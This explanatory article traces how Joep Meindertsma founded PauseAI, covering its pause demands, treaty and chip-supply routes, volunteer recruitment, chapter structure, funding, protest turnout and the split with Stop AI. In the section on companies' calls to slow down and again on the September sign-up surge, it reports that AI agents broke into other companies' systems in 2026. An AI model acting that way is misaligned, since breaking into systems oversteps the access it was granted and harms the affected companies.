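# How Joep Meindertsma built PauseAI as a volunteer movement

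## Why Meindertsma started PauseAI and how he expected a pause to come about

PauseAI is an international campaign group, run mostly by volunteers, that wants governments to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 because he was concerned about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently without control over its own future.

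Meindertsma is a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in political decisions, and ran Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. He became interested in AI risk through *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what might follow if machines became more intelligent than people. For about seven years the interest stayed abstract. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, he recalled thinking that the danger lay beyond his own lifetime and was "somebody else's problem to fix". OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed his mind. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he cried every few days for about two months, which he later understood as grief, similar to the response to a dangerous diagnosis. He also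 found it maddening that people who accepted that the risk was real carried on as if it were not.

That same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. By May, Meindertsma had put his job on hold and staged a first small protest in Brussels.

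Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI. Its *About Us* page names him as chair of the board and Maxime Fournes as chief executive of PauseAI Global, the international body Meindertsma founded. The page is undated, but no report of a change had appeared by early December 2026. PauseAI does not sign its policy texts, so their arguments count as the organisation's position. The interview with Greenberg is a better guide to Meindertsma's own reasoning.

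### What PauseAI demands

The group defines a pause as a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until it can be done safely and under democratic control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the systems companies are training to surpass it. The 2023 letter had called for a pause of at least six months, while Meindertsma's would last as long as safety requires. He told Greenberg that models already in use would stay legal and that smaller ones would be unaffected. Only the largest training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, would stop.

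PauseAI (2024) set specific thresholds in the October version of its proposal. Developers would have to guarantee safety before training any general system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or looks likely to exceed GPT-4. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve the release of models and any new training run above a certain size, for which the proposal suggests a much lower threshold of a billion parameters. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. The ban would become permanent if nobody works out how to keep a superhuman system under control. The GPT-4 threshold is out of date, since companies passed it long ago and it would now forbid training the kind of models that people use every day. More recently,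 PauseAI has used the phrase "frontier AI development" without giving a number.

Meindertsma said in 2024 that the pause could end and developers could resume once AI was "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against dangerous behaviour. Greenberg objected that a model able to find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and that no proof could restrict it to helping the first group. Meindertsma largely conceded the point. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and he did not know exactly how to define one. He would leave the standard to experts, but he also wanted societies to agree on who owns and controls such a system before development restarted.

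He defended the vagueness by arguing that democracies could end a pause whenever they chose but could not undo superhuman AI. He also thought the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system already exceeded 1%, which for him was enough to stop. If that figure is right, his argument for stopping under uncertainty is serious. But governments would not know what they were signing up to, or for how long, and his plan depends on them signing.

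### From the race to the two routes

PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which explains how the organisation expects its activities to bring about a pause, starts by asking why no pause exists yet. It attributes this to competition, a general failure to see how fast AI is improving, and a psychological resistance to taking in how bad things could get. It rules out a lack of concern among experts or the public, because it says 86% of AI researchers think the control problem is real and important and most of the public already wants AI slowed down.

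The argument rests mainly on competition. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the country that leads gains economic and strategic power, so each has a reason to continue even if the people in charge are frightened. Meindertsma suspected that the heads of the leading laboratories reason this way, and guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind think "rather me than somebody else". An earlier draft of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* states that the group expects no single company or country to pause. In its slightly softer 2024 proposal, PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once, and doubts only that any of them would hold back for long while others went ahead.

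Hence the pause has to be international, and PauseAI sees two ways to get one.

The first is a treaty. A small group of countries opens negotiations, others join, and the leaders sign at a summit. PauseAI says the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came about this way. Eventually every member of the United Nations should sign. Inspectors would then verify compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers.

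The second route, which doesn't require general agreement, is to halt the supply of AI chips by lobbying the companies involved and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use to train large models, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the entire AI industry would have to stop.

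Meindertsma described the same supply chain to Greenberg, but as a way to enforce a treaty that states had already agreed. Greenberg had raised the familiar worry that responsible developers would pause while unscrupulous ones caught up. Meindertsma agreed that a careless pause would have that effect and that fines would not prevent it. He proposed tracking chip sales so that a rogue developer could not get the hardware. Using the supply chain as a separate route, which is supposed to work without a treaty, is much more ambitious.

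### How the routes lead to four activities

PauseAI holds that a treaty requires public awareness, then public support, and finally politicians who feel responsible for acting. Its four activities follow fairly directly from these requirements. Protests and public information, such as articles, videos and talks, build awareness and support. According to Meindertsma, journalists cover a protest, people share the coverage, and a subject that few had considered becomes one they talk about. To lobby politicians, volunteers write to them, meet them, and ask them to put AI risk on the agenda and draft a treaty. Growing the movement comes first on PauseAI's list because it increases what the other activities can achieve, and protests also bring in recruits.

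Meindertsma had another reason for giving people things to do. He had noticed that many listeners responded to the subject with denial, or said that it would not matter if everyone died. He thought people found a terrible prospect harder to believe in when they could not do anything to prevent it, so more of them might accept the bad news if it came with a letter to write or a protest to join. He offered this as a hunch, without evidence, but it explains why PauseAI has relied so heavily on ordinary volunteers to campaign about a highly technical danger.

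The supply-chain route is less closely connected to these activities. It calls for pressure on three companies and a few governments, but PauseAI describes its lobbying as contact with politicians about the agenda and a treaty, and none of its four listed activities targets a chip company. A larger movement would presumably help here too. In practice, the treaty has remained the public demand. Boero (2026) reports in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that Pause IA, the French group, called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

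### Why would the leading states sign?

Those two embassies represent the hardest part of the plan. PauseAI says the core problem in politics is a lack of information and emotional insight, which lobbying and protest might fix. But the same document admits that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down because of the economic and strategic benefits, in which case informing them would not be enough.

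If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Goodwill can't stop them without enforcement. But if both governments come to believe that whoever builds superhuman AI first will lose control of it, each would rather stop, provided it can be assured that the other will stop too. PauseAI's plan works only if campaigners can convince both governments of this danger and inspections are good enough to maintain that assurance. However, a mass movement in democracies has no obvious way of putting pressure on Beijing.

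Other organisations have tried to design treaties around this difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China and focuses on giving members assurance. The halt it proposes could last decades. Under Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, states would sign now but halt unsafe training only once AI came too close to escaping control. This makes signing easier, since states give up nothing today. But someone would have to recognise in time that AI was getting too close, and Meindertsma doubted that tests of AI models could do this reliably. He told Greenberg that tests were likely to miss some capabilities, and that a model could gain new ones after training when users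 connected it to other tools.

Outside the movement, opinion on a treaty is divided. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a Dutch professor of AI and robot law, predicted in NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* that China would never take part and that the United States would therefore not pause either. The philosopher of technology Lode Lauwaert was more hopeful in the same report, noting that the world had rejected human cloning before any scandal occurred. Cloning is probably a weak precedent, because no country expected to gain much wealth or military strength from it. Suspicion of China is politically influential whether or not it is correct. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used it to argue against even a partial slowdown, and praised President Trump's instinct to treat AI as a contest to be won.

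### Why would a chip supplier stop?

The supply-chain route does not require many signatures. Another advantage, which PauseAI does not spell out, is that the Netherlands and Taiwan are not leading the race to build frontier models, so they would give up income but not a lead.

PauseAI names lobbying as the method but doesn't explain why a company would agree to abandon its most valuable market, or why a government would force it to. The US government has the most leverage over Nvidia, but it also has a great deal to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth depended on those shares. A government that cut off the chip supply would therefore reduce its own voters' savings. If the US government wanted the chips, the smaller states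 would have to defy it to cut off the supply, which would be especially hard for Taiwan.

A halt in sales would also leave every installed chip running, so companies could keep training with those. Nvidia would be easier to replace than TSMC or ASML, because competitors such as Google also design AI chips and would take many of its orders if it withdrew alone. A stop at TSMC or ASML would reduce the supply of chips much more, though slowly.

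PauseAI itself expects hardware controls to become less effective over time. In its 2024 proposal, it warns that better chips and algorithms are making training cheaper, and that a few thousand dollars might one day buy enough computation to train a superintelligent model. It suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and the progress of computer hardware. Both limits would affect far more than a handful of AI companies, so states would have more to agree on.

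### The companies' own call to slow down

Events in 2026 were mostly consistent with PauseAI's premise that no company will stop alone. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk soon said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step by itself, giving outside evaluators continuous access to its work. Limits on the rate of progress would wait for coordination among companies and then among governments, and by "pacing" he did not mean halting. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition which, Axios reported, acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone. However, Altman said that OpenAI had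 paused its own training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. This counts against the flat claim in PauseAI's earlier draft that no single company would pause, but not against the 2024 proposal, in which PauseAI doubted only that a company would stop for long while its rivals carried on.

Amodei's reasons were that break-in and the growing part AI plays in building its own successors. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. Meindertsma had accepted that a pause could come too early, but he judged the timing by how much risk the next model carried. Amodei judges it by what researchers could do with the extra time, and by that test the campaign began about three years too early.

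## Recruiting volunteers and setting up national chapters

Meindertsma began recruiting in 2023 by opening a server on Discord, a group chat app. The first members met in weekly group calls. Some of them then started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or contacting politicians. Most had never organised anything before. The fullest account of what followed is da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal that Meindertsma's successor and a colleague wrote in about June 2026. They had a reason to present the organisation well, but they also admit to several failures.

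### From newcomer to volunteer

PauseAI divides a recruit's path into six steps, which it calls the "member journey". Someone hears about PauseAI through social media, a newspaper, a podcast or a search engine. They visit the website, where every page is meant both to inform them and to steer them towards joining. They become a member by filling in a form about where they live and how they can help, and receive an invitation to the Discord server, where most of the work happens. The onboarding team, itself made up of volunteers, then contacts them and suggests a team or a vacancy. Members formally become volunteers once they have found a team, are willing to give time and have signed the volunteer agreement. Finally, they start contributing to the team.

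Joining is very easy, and most people go no further. In its undated roadmap, PauseAI reports more than 2,000 Discord members and more than 100 volunteers, so perhaps one member in twenty had moved from reading and chatting to regular work.

The fourth step is meant to close that gap. In the older version of the process, PauseAI invited each new volunteer to a one-to-one call and asked them to take part in a local group, start one or join a team. By early 2026, PauseAI was holding group welcome calls every two weeks, with one-to-one calls as an extra. It also sorted tasks by how long they took: five minutes to share a post, an hour to write a letter, five hours to attend a protest or meet a politician. It asked volunteers in regular roles on its digital teams for two to five hours a week over three months.

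In a comment on the 2026 appeal, one software developer described how he became a volunteer. In January he watched a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference and joined the Discord server, where members welcomed him and invited him to online meetups. In February he went to a PauseAI conference in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his worry. It took that meeting to persuade him that he could make a difference. He then went further than most recruits do, quitting his job and volunteering full time from March.

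### The growth rules and their reasons

PauseAI asks volunteers to use public channels rather than private messages and to keep online meetings open. This lets strangers join in and help, and makes the group easier to trust. It also wants volunteers to publish their flyers, documents and website code under open licences so that others can reuse them. New chapters can save a lot of work by copying the entire website and translating it.

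Organisers should make big requests of people and give them real responsibility, even if the organisers lose some control, on the theory that people who feel in control are more likely to act. PauseAI says in its statement of values that it relies on volunteers because they can get things done without much funding, and because many AI safety organisations use only paid employees, which leaves willing outsiders with little to do. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one PauseAI volunteer, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold. She has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns, given public talks and helped to arrange an emergency protest.

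PauseAI believes that movements grow mostly through personal contact, and it encourages members to make friends as well as work together, because a shared goal alone doesn't make people feel at home. Da Rui and Fournes support this with research on earlier movements, including the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI will attract plenty of strangers through a website and a chat server, but few of them will do anything risky or demanding until they know other members.

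PauseAI has a rule against party politics because it thinks people bundle their opinions into left and right, and it wants to keep AI safety out of both bundles while it still can. Members may worry about extinction, cyberattacks or the effect of AI on democracy, provided they all want a pause. They may also use AI for the campaign, because PauseAI does not want them competing over who rejects AI most completely.

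This breadth makes recruiting easier, but it also brings in people with other priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated, in a comment on the appeal, that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The Australian chapter responds by focusing on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. Not every chapter seems to manage this. Someone who attended a London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned existential risk.

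### How a chapter starts

A national chapter begins when someone announces on Discord that they plan to start one. Under PauseAI's instructions, the founder contacts the Oversight team at PauseAI Global for money and materials, adapts the logo and flyers, and sets up a group chat on an app popular in the country. Recruiting starts among people who already follow AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. PauseAI also recommends a launch event like the one Fournes held for the French chapter. The founder rents a good venue a few months ahead and invites speakers, journalists and possible volunteers, and PauseAI Global reimburses the cost.

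The chapter then runs PauseAI's work in its country. It sets national strategy, organises events, coaches local groups and deals with politicians and the press, typically with its own website and legal entity. PauseAI Global expects it to follow the general strategy but adapt it to local conditions. In return, PauseAI Global supplies the Discord server, the newsletter, coaching and printed materials. It also awards microgrants, small sums that volunteers can spend on events or other projects, and had paid out more than €40,000 by the time of the undated roadmap. Chapters can apply for these grants, though PauseAI Global encourages them to raise their own money too.

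The German chapter uses the same process to start local groups in cities. A local leader emerges among the volunteers, or the chapter finds one through effective altruism and AI safety groups. A full-time volunteer who manages the country's local groups plans a first event with the people there, travels to the city, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter adds it to a table that tracks each group's performance. The chapter offers topics and activities for meetings, but groups often try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the ones that work. If a group's leader leaves, the chapter takes responsibility for keeping the group stable.

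PauseAI trains organisers from different countries together at PauseCon, the conference that the software developer attended in Brussels. The first PauseCon, in London in 2025, drew more than 50 people, and the Brussels one drew about 80 from 15 countries. According to da Rui and Fournes, within weeks of the Brussels conference, attendees founded a Belgian chapter and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk. In *PauseCon London ’26*, PauseAI invited applications for a September 2026 event, with free places and three nights' accommodation for people ready to volunteer significant time.

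### What went wrong

The German chapter's last responsibility guards against a common failure. Early groups depended on one or two people and sometimes ended when those people became busy or moved away. Da Rui and Fournes compare growth at this stage to a random walk.

PauseAI Global also relied heavily on a few people. According to a list from Meindertsma's time, four people led ten of PauseAI's sixteen volunteer teams. Meindertsma ran funding, social media and microgrants, while Felix de Simone ran oversight, lobbying and the organisers' team. The rule about handing over responsibility had evidently not produced enough leaders to share the work.

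Around twenty people made up the leadership, and a different selection of them attended each meeting. They made decisions in what da Rui and Fournes call a "sprawling Discord server". Open channels suit recruitment because newcomers can see what is going on and join in, but anyone who missed a conversation has to search for what was decided, and people at the next meeting may reopen a question without knowing it was settled.

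Da Rui and Fournes also report that the first team retreat produced no clear results. Until 2026, PauseAI had no way to count the participants in its campaigns, so it could not have known which ones worked.

### The reorganisation since December 2025

In September 2025, when it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute for more paid staff and advertised four posts. Fournes took over that December, and a small paid executive team replaced the leadership group of twenty. According to PauseAI in March 2026, this team sets strategy, allocates resources and coordinates the chapters. An organising director, Irina Tavera, manages the national directors, and a communications director, Jonathan Moody, handles messaging and the press. The executive team reports to the board, which Meindertsma chairs. Senior volunteers and chapter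 leaders can give their views through an advisory council.

PauseAI moved its decisions from Discord to Notion, an online workspace for documents and databases, under the rule that anything not written down does not exist. It also adopted a Federation Charter, under which every chapter accepts the same values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Each chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them, and decides almost everything else itself.

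To enforce this, PauseAI Global licenses its name to the chapters and can revoke the licence. It also planned to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so that it could withdraw those too, but had not finished this by mid-2026. PauseAI's *Code of conduct* applies to individuals and sets out penalties ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. Da Rui and Fournes say the purpose is to let the movement grow quickly without its values changing.

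In the charter that holds the federation together, PauseAI calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place and says that it does not want AI development to stop permanently. In September 2025, PauseAI had removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it to mean a short pause. Governments could agree on binding standards long before anyone knows how to control a superhuman system. Read literally, this is a weaker demand than the open-ended pause Meindertsma wanted, although PauseAI's statement of values keeps his condition.

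Much of Meindertsma's model survives below the executive team. Newcomers still join through the website and Discord, volunteers do most of the work in the chapters, and experienced organisers train new ones. But active volunteers no longer gain a share in running PauseAI Global just by taking part. It is too early to say whether the new structure works better. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters delivered the most visible results of early 2026, and that most of the planning for those results came before the change.

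### Numbers, and the money after October 2026

By June 2026, PauseAI had spent under $600,000 since its founding, or less than $200,000 a year on average. It had more than fifteen national groups, and around 200 people applied to volunteer each month. France was the first chapter able to support itself, with over a hundred paying members, its own paid staff and ten local groups founded since December. These are the organisation's own figures, and the number of applications doesn't measure how much work volunteers did. Da Rui and Fournes said newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in.

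They estimated that keeping the executive team going would cost a minimum of $300,000 a year, at least 50% more than PauseAI had been spending. Paying staff made the organisation less dependent on a few overworked volunteers but more dependent on donors. PauseAI's money was due to run out in October. PauseAI UK made a separate appeal in mid-2026, when it had about three months of funding left.

PauseAI soon reported a large donation that would keep it going for roughly two more months, until about December. If the money ran out, it planned to return to being run by volunteers. A member of PauseAI Australia said the chapter would continue in any case, since it did not rely on central funding.

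In September, the number of recruits jumped for reasons that had little to do with PauseAI's own recruiting. The summer's break-ins by AI agents were in the news, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. That is too many people to onboard personally. Half-hour calls with 10,000 people would take 5,000 hours, or 1,000 weeks for a volunteer who gives five hours a week.

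PauseAI was still active after October. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, a small fraction of the number who had signed up in September. By early December, when the two extra months were due to end, there was no news of a closure or a large new grant.

### Could stronger political actors take over the movement?

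A commenter on the appeal passed on a group chat's objection that a movement may lack the skill to direct the public concern it gathers. Companies or politicians with more skill could then use that concern for their own ends. The result might be a law that entrenches the leading AI companies or leaves China alone in the lead. The group cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American railway regulator, as an example of hostile interests taking over a public body.

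Another commenter replied that this counts against every attempt at regulation, since all of them need political support. That is mostly right, though the first commenter fairly answered that people who negotiate in private leave less for others to seize. A reply from a commenter at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, is probably better. The commenter argued that public concern about AI will produce a movement anyway, and that if PauseAI doesn't lead it, a group that cares about jobs or copyright will.

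PauseAI accepted that a takeover was a real threat and said it had designed the organisation to prevent one. It relies on a single precise demand, shared control between the centre and the chapters, a nonpartisan stance, and members who can recognise the signs of a takeover. A director of PauseAI Australia gave the example of a meeting of chapters where a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines came up. Within minutes, a representative who had campaigned on climate change warned that companies might set up a sham scheme, and described how this had happened with greenwashing.

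These safeguards let PauseAI Global cut off a chapter that outsiders have taken over, but they can't stop a government from responding to the public pressure PauseAI creates with a licensing law that only the largest AI companies can afford. The movement's precise demand helps, because anyone can see that a law that lets frontier training continue is not a pause. Central control also brings a risk, because once PauseAI Global owns the chapters' domains and accounts, whoever controls the executive team could control them all. The board would be the main check.

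### Two organisations called PauseAI

Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a legally separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes noted at the top of their appeal that it has different leaders and a different approach, and that they were not writing about it. Several readers found this inadequate. One argued that the public credits each organisation with what the other does, and that only a new name would change this. Another objected that Elmore had personally attacked them and others in AI safety on Twitter, and refused to donate to PauseAI Global while the two organisations shared a name.

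Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended Elmore's posts to a reader who was considering donating to the group, in the comments on PauseAI Global's fundraising appeal. Cuba argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear almost nothing but praise on Twitter, so it is valuable to tell them that the work is wrong.

PauseAI Global had done a lot to blur the distinction between itself and PauseAI US. De Simone, who led three of its volunteer teams under Meindertsma, was by then one of the three employees of PauseAI US. In September 2025, PauseAI included in a list of its progress American volunteers' successful campaign to persuade senators to drop a ban on state AI laws. Its undated *About Us* page lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. PauseAI US also used the name PauseCon for a lobbying conference it planned for Washington in April 2026.

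PauseAI has since replied more bluntly by formally withdrawing its endorsement of PauseAI US, a move discussed on the online forum LessWrong in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One participant suggested that a funder might try to strike a deal in which Elmore gave up the name to the international organisation. That would answer the objection more directly. Withdrawing the endorsement makes clear that PauseAI Global does not stand behind Elmore's posts, but it leaves two campaigns called PauseAI, and most people who see the name in a headline won't know which one it means.

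## Protesting within the law, and the history behind that choice

Seven people came to PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023. They gathered where Sam Altman of OpenAI was due to speak. Meindertsma told a journalist that it was probably the world's first protest against AI as a threat to human existence. The journalist talked to them for half an hour, and an article appeared in Politico. In 2024 Meindertsma told Greenberg that he remembered the headline calling them a "rag-tag" group, and that he thought the article was fair.

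A protest of seven people is too small to put pressure on a government, but it can attract press coverage. PauseAI chose locations that helped explain the protest, such as an AI company's office, a parliament or the venue of a relevant event, preferably with people passing by. But press coverage depended on novelty. By April 2024, Meindertsma said, journalists had covered the first protests well and later ones hardly at all. He worried that pausing AI would become a boring subject, and he was putting more effort into recruitment and treating protests as a small part of the work.

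Protests also had to offer something to the people who attended. Before a round of protests in October 2023, organisers wrote in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* that money and intellectual support could not replace turning up in person, and they promised camaraderie and drinks afterwards. If movements grow through personal ties, as PauseAI believes, this socialising may have helped the movement as much as the press coverage did. Many early protesters were software or AI engineers. Meindertsma thought this made them an unusual group, but he wanted a wider range of people.

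### Turnout from 2023 to 2026

At first, PauseAI's protests spread to new places faster than they grew in size. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The International PauseAI Protest*, advertised protests in seven countries on 21 October 2023, though the organisers' announcement the day before listed seven locations in six countries. In May 2024 there were protests in thirteen countries, but the individual crowds were small. A month earlier, Meindertsma had estimated that the largest protest so far drew perhaps 20 people.

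London became the main centre. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that only he and one other campaigner attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. In June 2025 PauseAI returned to Google DeepMind with between 40 and 75 people. The first PauseCon took place that month. Miller has since explained that conferences help to fill protests because people sign up more readily to hear speakers, and organisers can then invite them to the protest.

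The march of 28 February 2026 was much bigger. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to Google's and Meta's, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes, and several smaller organisations. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gave an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. No other count supports the "thousands" that a volunteer remembered in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026).

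Mills reports that PauseAI called its rally of about 1,000 people on 21 November 2026 its largest yet. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion brought hundreds to Downing Street for their own march, whose demands included limits on data centres.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), an appeal for funding, that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled about every seven months. That matches a rise from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, which is 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or one every 6.9 months.

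But the 300 included the other organisations' supporters. Miller himself wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers, so a commenter on the appeal counted only 150 for PauseAI. The same commenter gave two different figures for June 2025. These choices change the answer a good deal:

| Starting point | Months to February 2026 | Doubling time, counting 300 | Doubling time, counting 150 |
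|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 (7 people) | 33 | 6.1 months | 7.5 months |
| UK, November 2023 (20) | 27 | 6.9 months | 9.3 months |
| UK, May 2024 (20) | 21 | 5.4 months | 7.2 months |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 (75) | 8 | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 (40) | 8 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |

Seven months is a reasonable middle value, but turnout didn't double steadily. It was flat between November 2023 and May 2024 and fell in February 2025, so most of the growth came in the last year. Miller accepted that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. He thought 150 was somewhat too low, because more people had signed up through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug and many supported both. His main point, that the protests were growing and the growth was speeding up, is true on either count.

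He also said that the February 2025 protest was small because he had been too busy to put much work into it, and that attendance always depends heavily on the organisers' effort. This doesn't fit well with his theory that progress in AI will be the main cause of PauseAI's growth. An organiser in San Francisco reported in 2025 that protests there had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, even though AI had kept improving.

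If crowds had doubled every seven months from 300, a little over 700 people would have attended on 21 November 2026. PauseAI reported more, but the rally followed the September surge in sign-ups, so a sudden jump after alarming events explains the turnout better than steady doubling does.

### The protesters' code and Meindertsma's view of the law

PauseAI asks everyone who joins a protest to accept a code of conduct. It expects them to avoid physical and verbal aggression, not to provoke others, and to treat police and bystanders with respect. They must obey every applicable law, and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. They also promise to report any violations they see, and to put "action over doom" by talking about what people can do about AI rather than dwelling on catastrophe.

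PauseAI gives a practical reason for nonviolence: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause." It gives no separate reason for obeying the law. Miller uses more moral language, writing that PauseAI UK takes the "moral high ground" and that its commitment to nonviolence is absolute. But he was describing the British chapter in 2026, so his words don't show what Meindertsma thought.

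In 2024 Meindertsma said that disruptive action was not justified "at the moment", and that he did not see himself leading a movement that "isn't completely legal". The first remark leaves room for disruption if the danger grew or other methods failed. The second is firmer, but it concerns only what he was willing to lead, and people can think civil disobedience is sometimes right without wanting to organise it. He may have had a moral objection to breaking the law, but neither remark establishes that.

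The rest of his plan gives practical reasons to stay within the law. PauseAI wants politicians to meet its volunteers, and a politician risks less by meeting someone who writes letters than someone awaiting trial. It also recruits people who have never campaigned. The 2023 forum post raised the question of whether employers would discriminate against people just for protesting, and an arrest would add to that worry. These are good reasons for a young organisation, but they would weaken if lawful pressure stopped working.

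Legal protest can still cause some disruption. The February march briefly stopped traffic on a major London road, and speakers led chants outside the companies' offices. PauseAI rules out breaking the law to cause disruption. Since Meindertsma stepped down, this rule no longer depends on which protests he is willing to lead, because PauseAI Global can withdraw its name from a chapter that ignores the movement's code.

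### Stop AI and the radical fringe

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil disobedience, according to Morgan (2026) in the online magazine UnHerd. PauseAI did not allow it, so they helped to found Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. Its members have blocked entrances and chained doors shut, and police have arrested some of them outside OpenAI's offices.

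Stop AI also saw the resulting trial as a way to reach the public. In November 2025 an investigator working for the defence served Altman with a subpoena on stage at an event in San Francisco, using a power to compel testimony that a lawful march doesn't provide. The group said it would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction.

A radical group can also help moderates who disapprove of it, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. If one organisation is blocking doors, another that asks for a meeting looks more reasonable, and politicians can respond to the cause by dealing with the moderate group. On this view, PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI without breaking any laws itself.

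But it works only if the public can tell the two apart, and someone who knows little about AI could easily confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. The danger became clear that same November. Stop AI's leader, Matthew Hall, said Kirchner had hit him in a dispute over the group's money and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared. A member warned police that he might be a threat to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

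PauseAI condemned his actions and said it had no affiliation with him or Stop AI. It had to answer for someone it couldn't control, which is the best argument against relying on a radical fringe. One serious attack on an AI company could make every campaigner for a pause look dangerous. The damage this time seems to have been limited, since PauseAI held its biggest march up to then three months later, but nobody at a company had been hurt. There is also little sign that Stop AI's blockades helped PauseAI, whose membership surged long after them.

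Legal protests can also attract attention. In September 2025 Reichstadter, who had by then left Stop AI, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began a similar protest outside Google DeepMind. Business Insider and The Verge covered both protests, though neither company responded. The two men got the coverage that Meindertsma's later protests lacked, but few volunteers could use the same method safely.

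### How earlier campaigns won

Meindertsma has said little in public about how earlier movements succeeded. He told Greenberg that past protests had been very effective at raising awareness, but gave no examples. The precedents he does cite are the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-damaging CFCs, and the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. Both support his hope for a treaty, but they are much weaker evidence on whether street protests would help to get one. The comparisons with genetically modified crops and nuclear power come from Gideon Futerman, another campaigner, and it was Meindertsma's successors who turned to scholars of social movements.

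Public pressure helped bring about national bans on ozone-depleting gases in the late 1970s, and campaigners later pushed governments to tighten the Montreal Protocol. But expert advice to governments and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also mattered, and manufacturers could develop substitutes to sell. A company that stopped building frontier AI would have no comparable substitute to sell. Blinding lasers are an even weaker parallel, because states banned them before armies depended on them.

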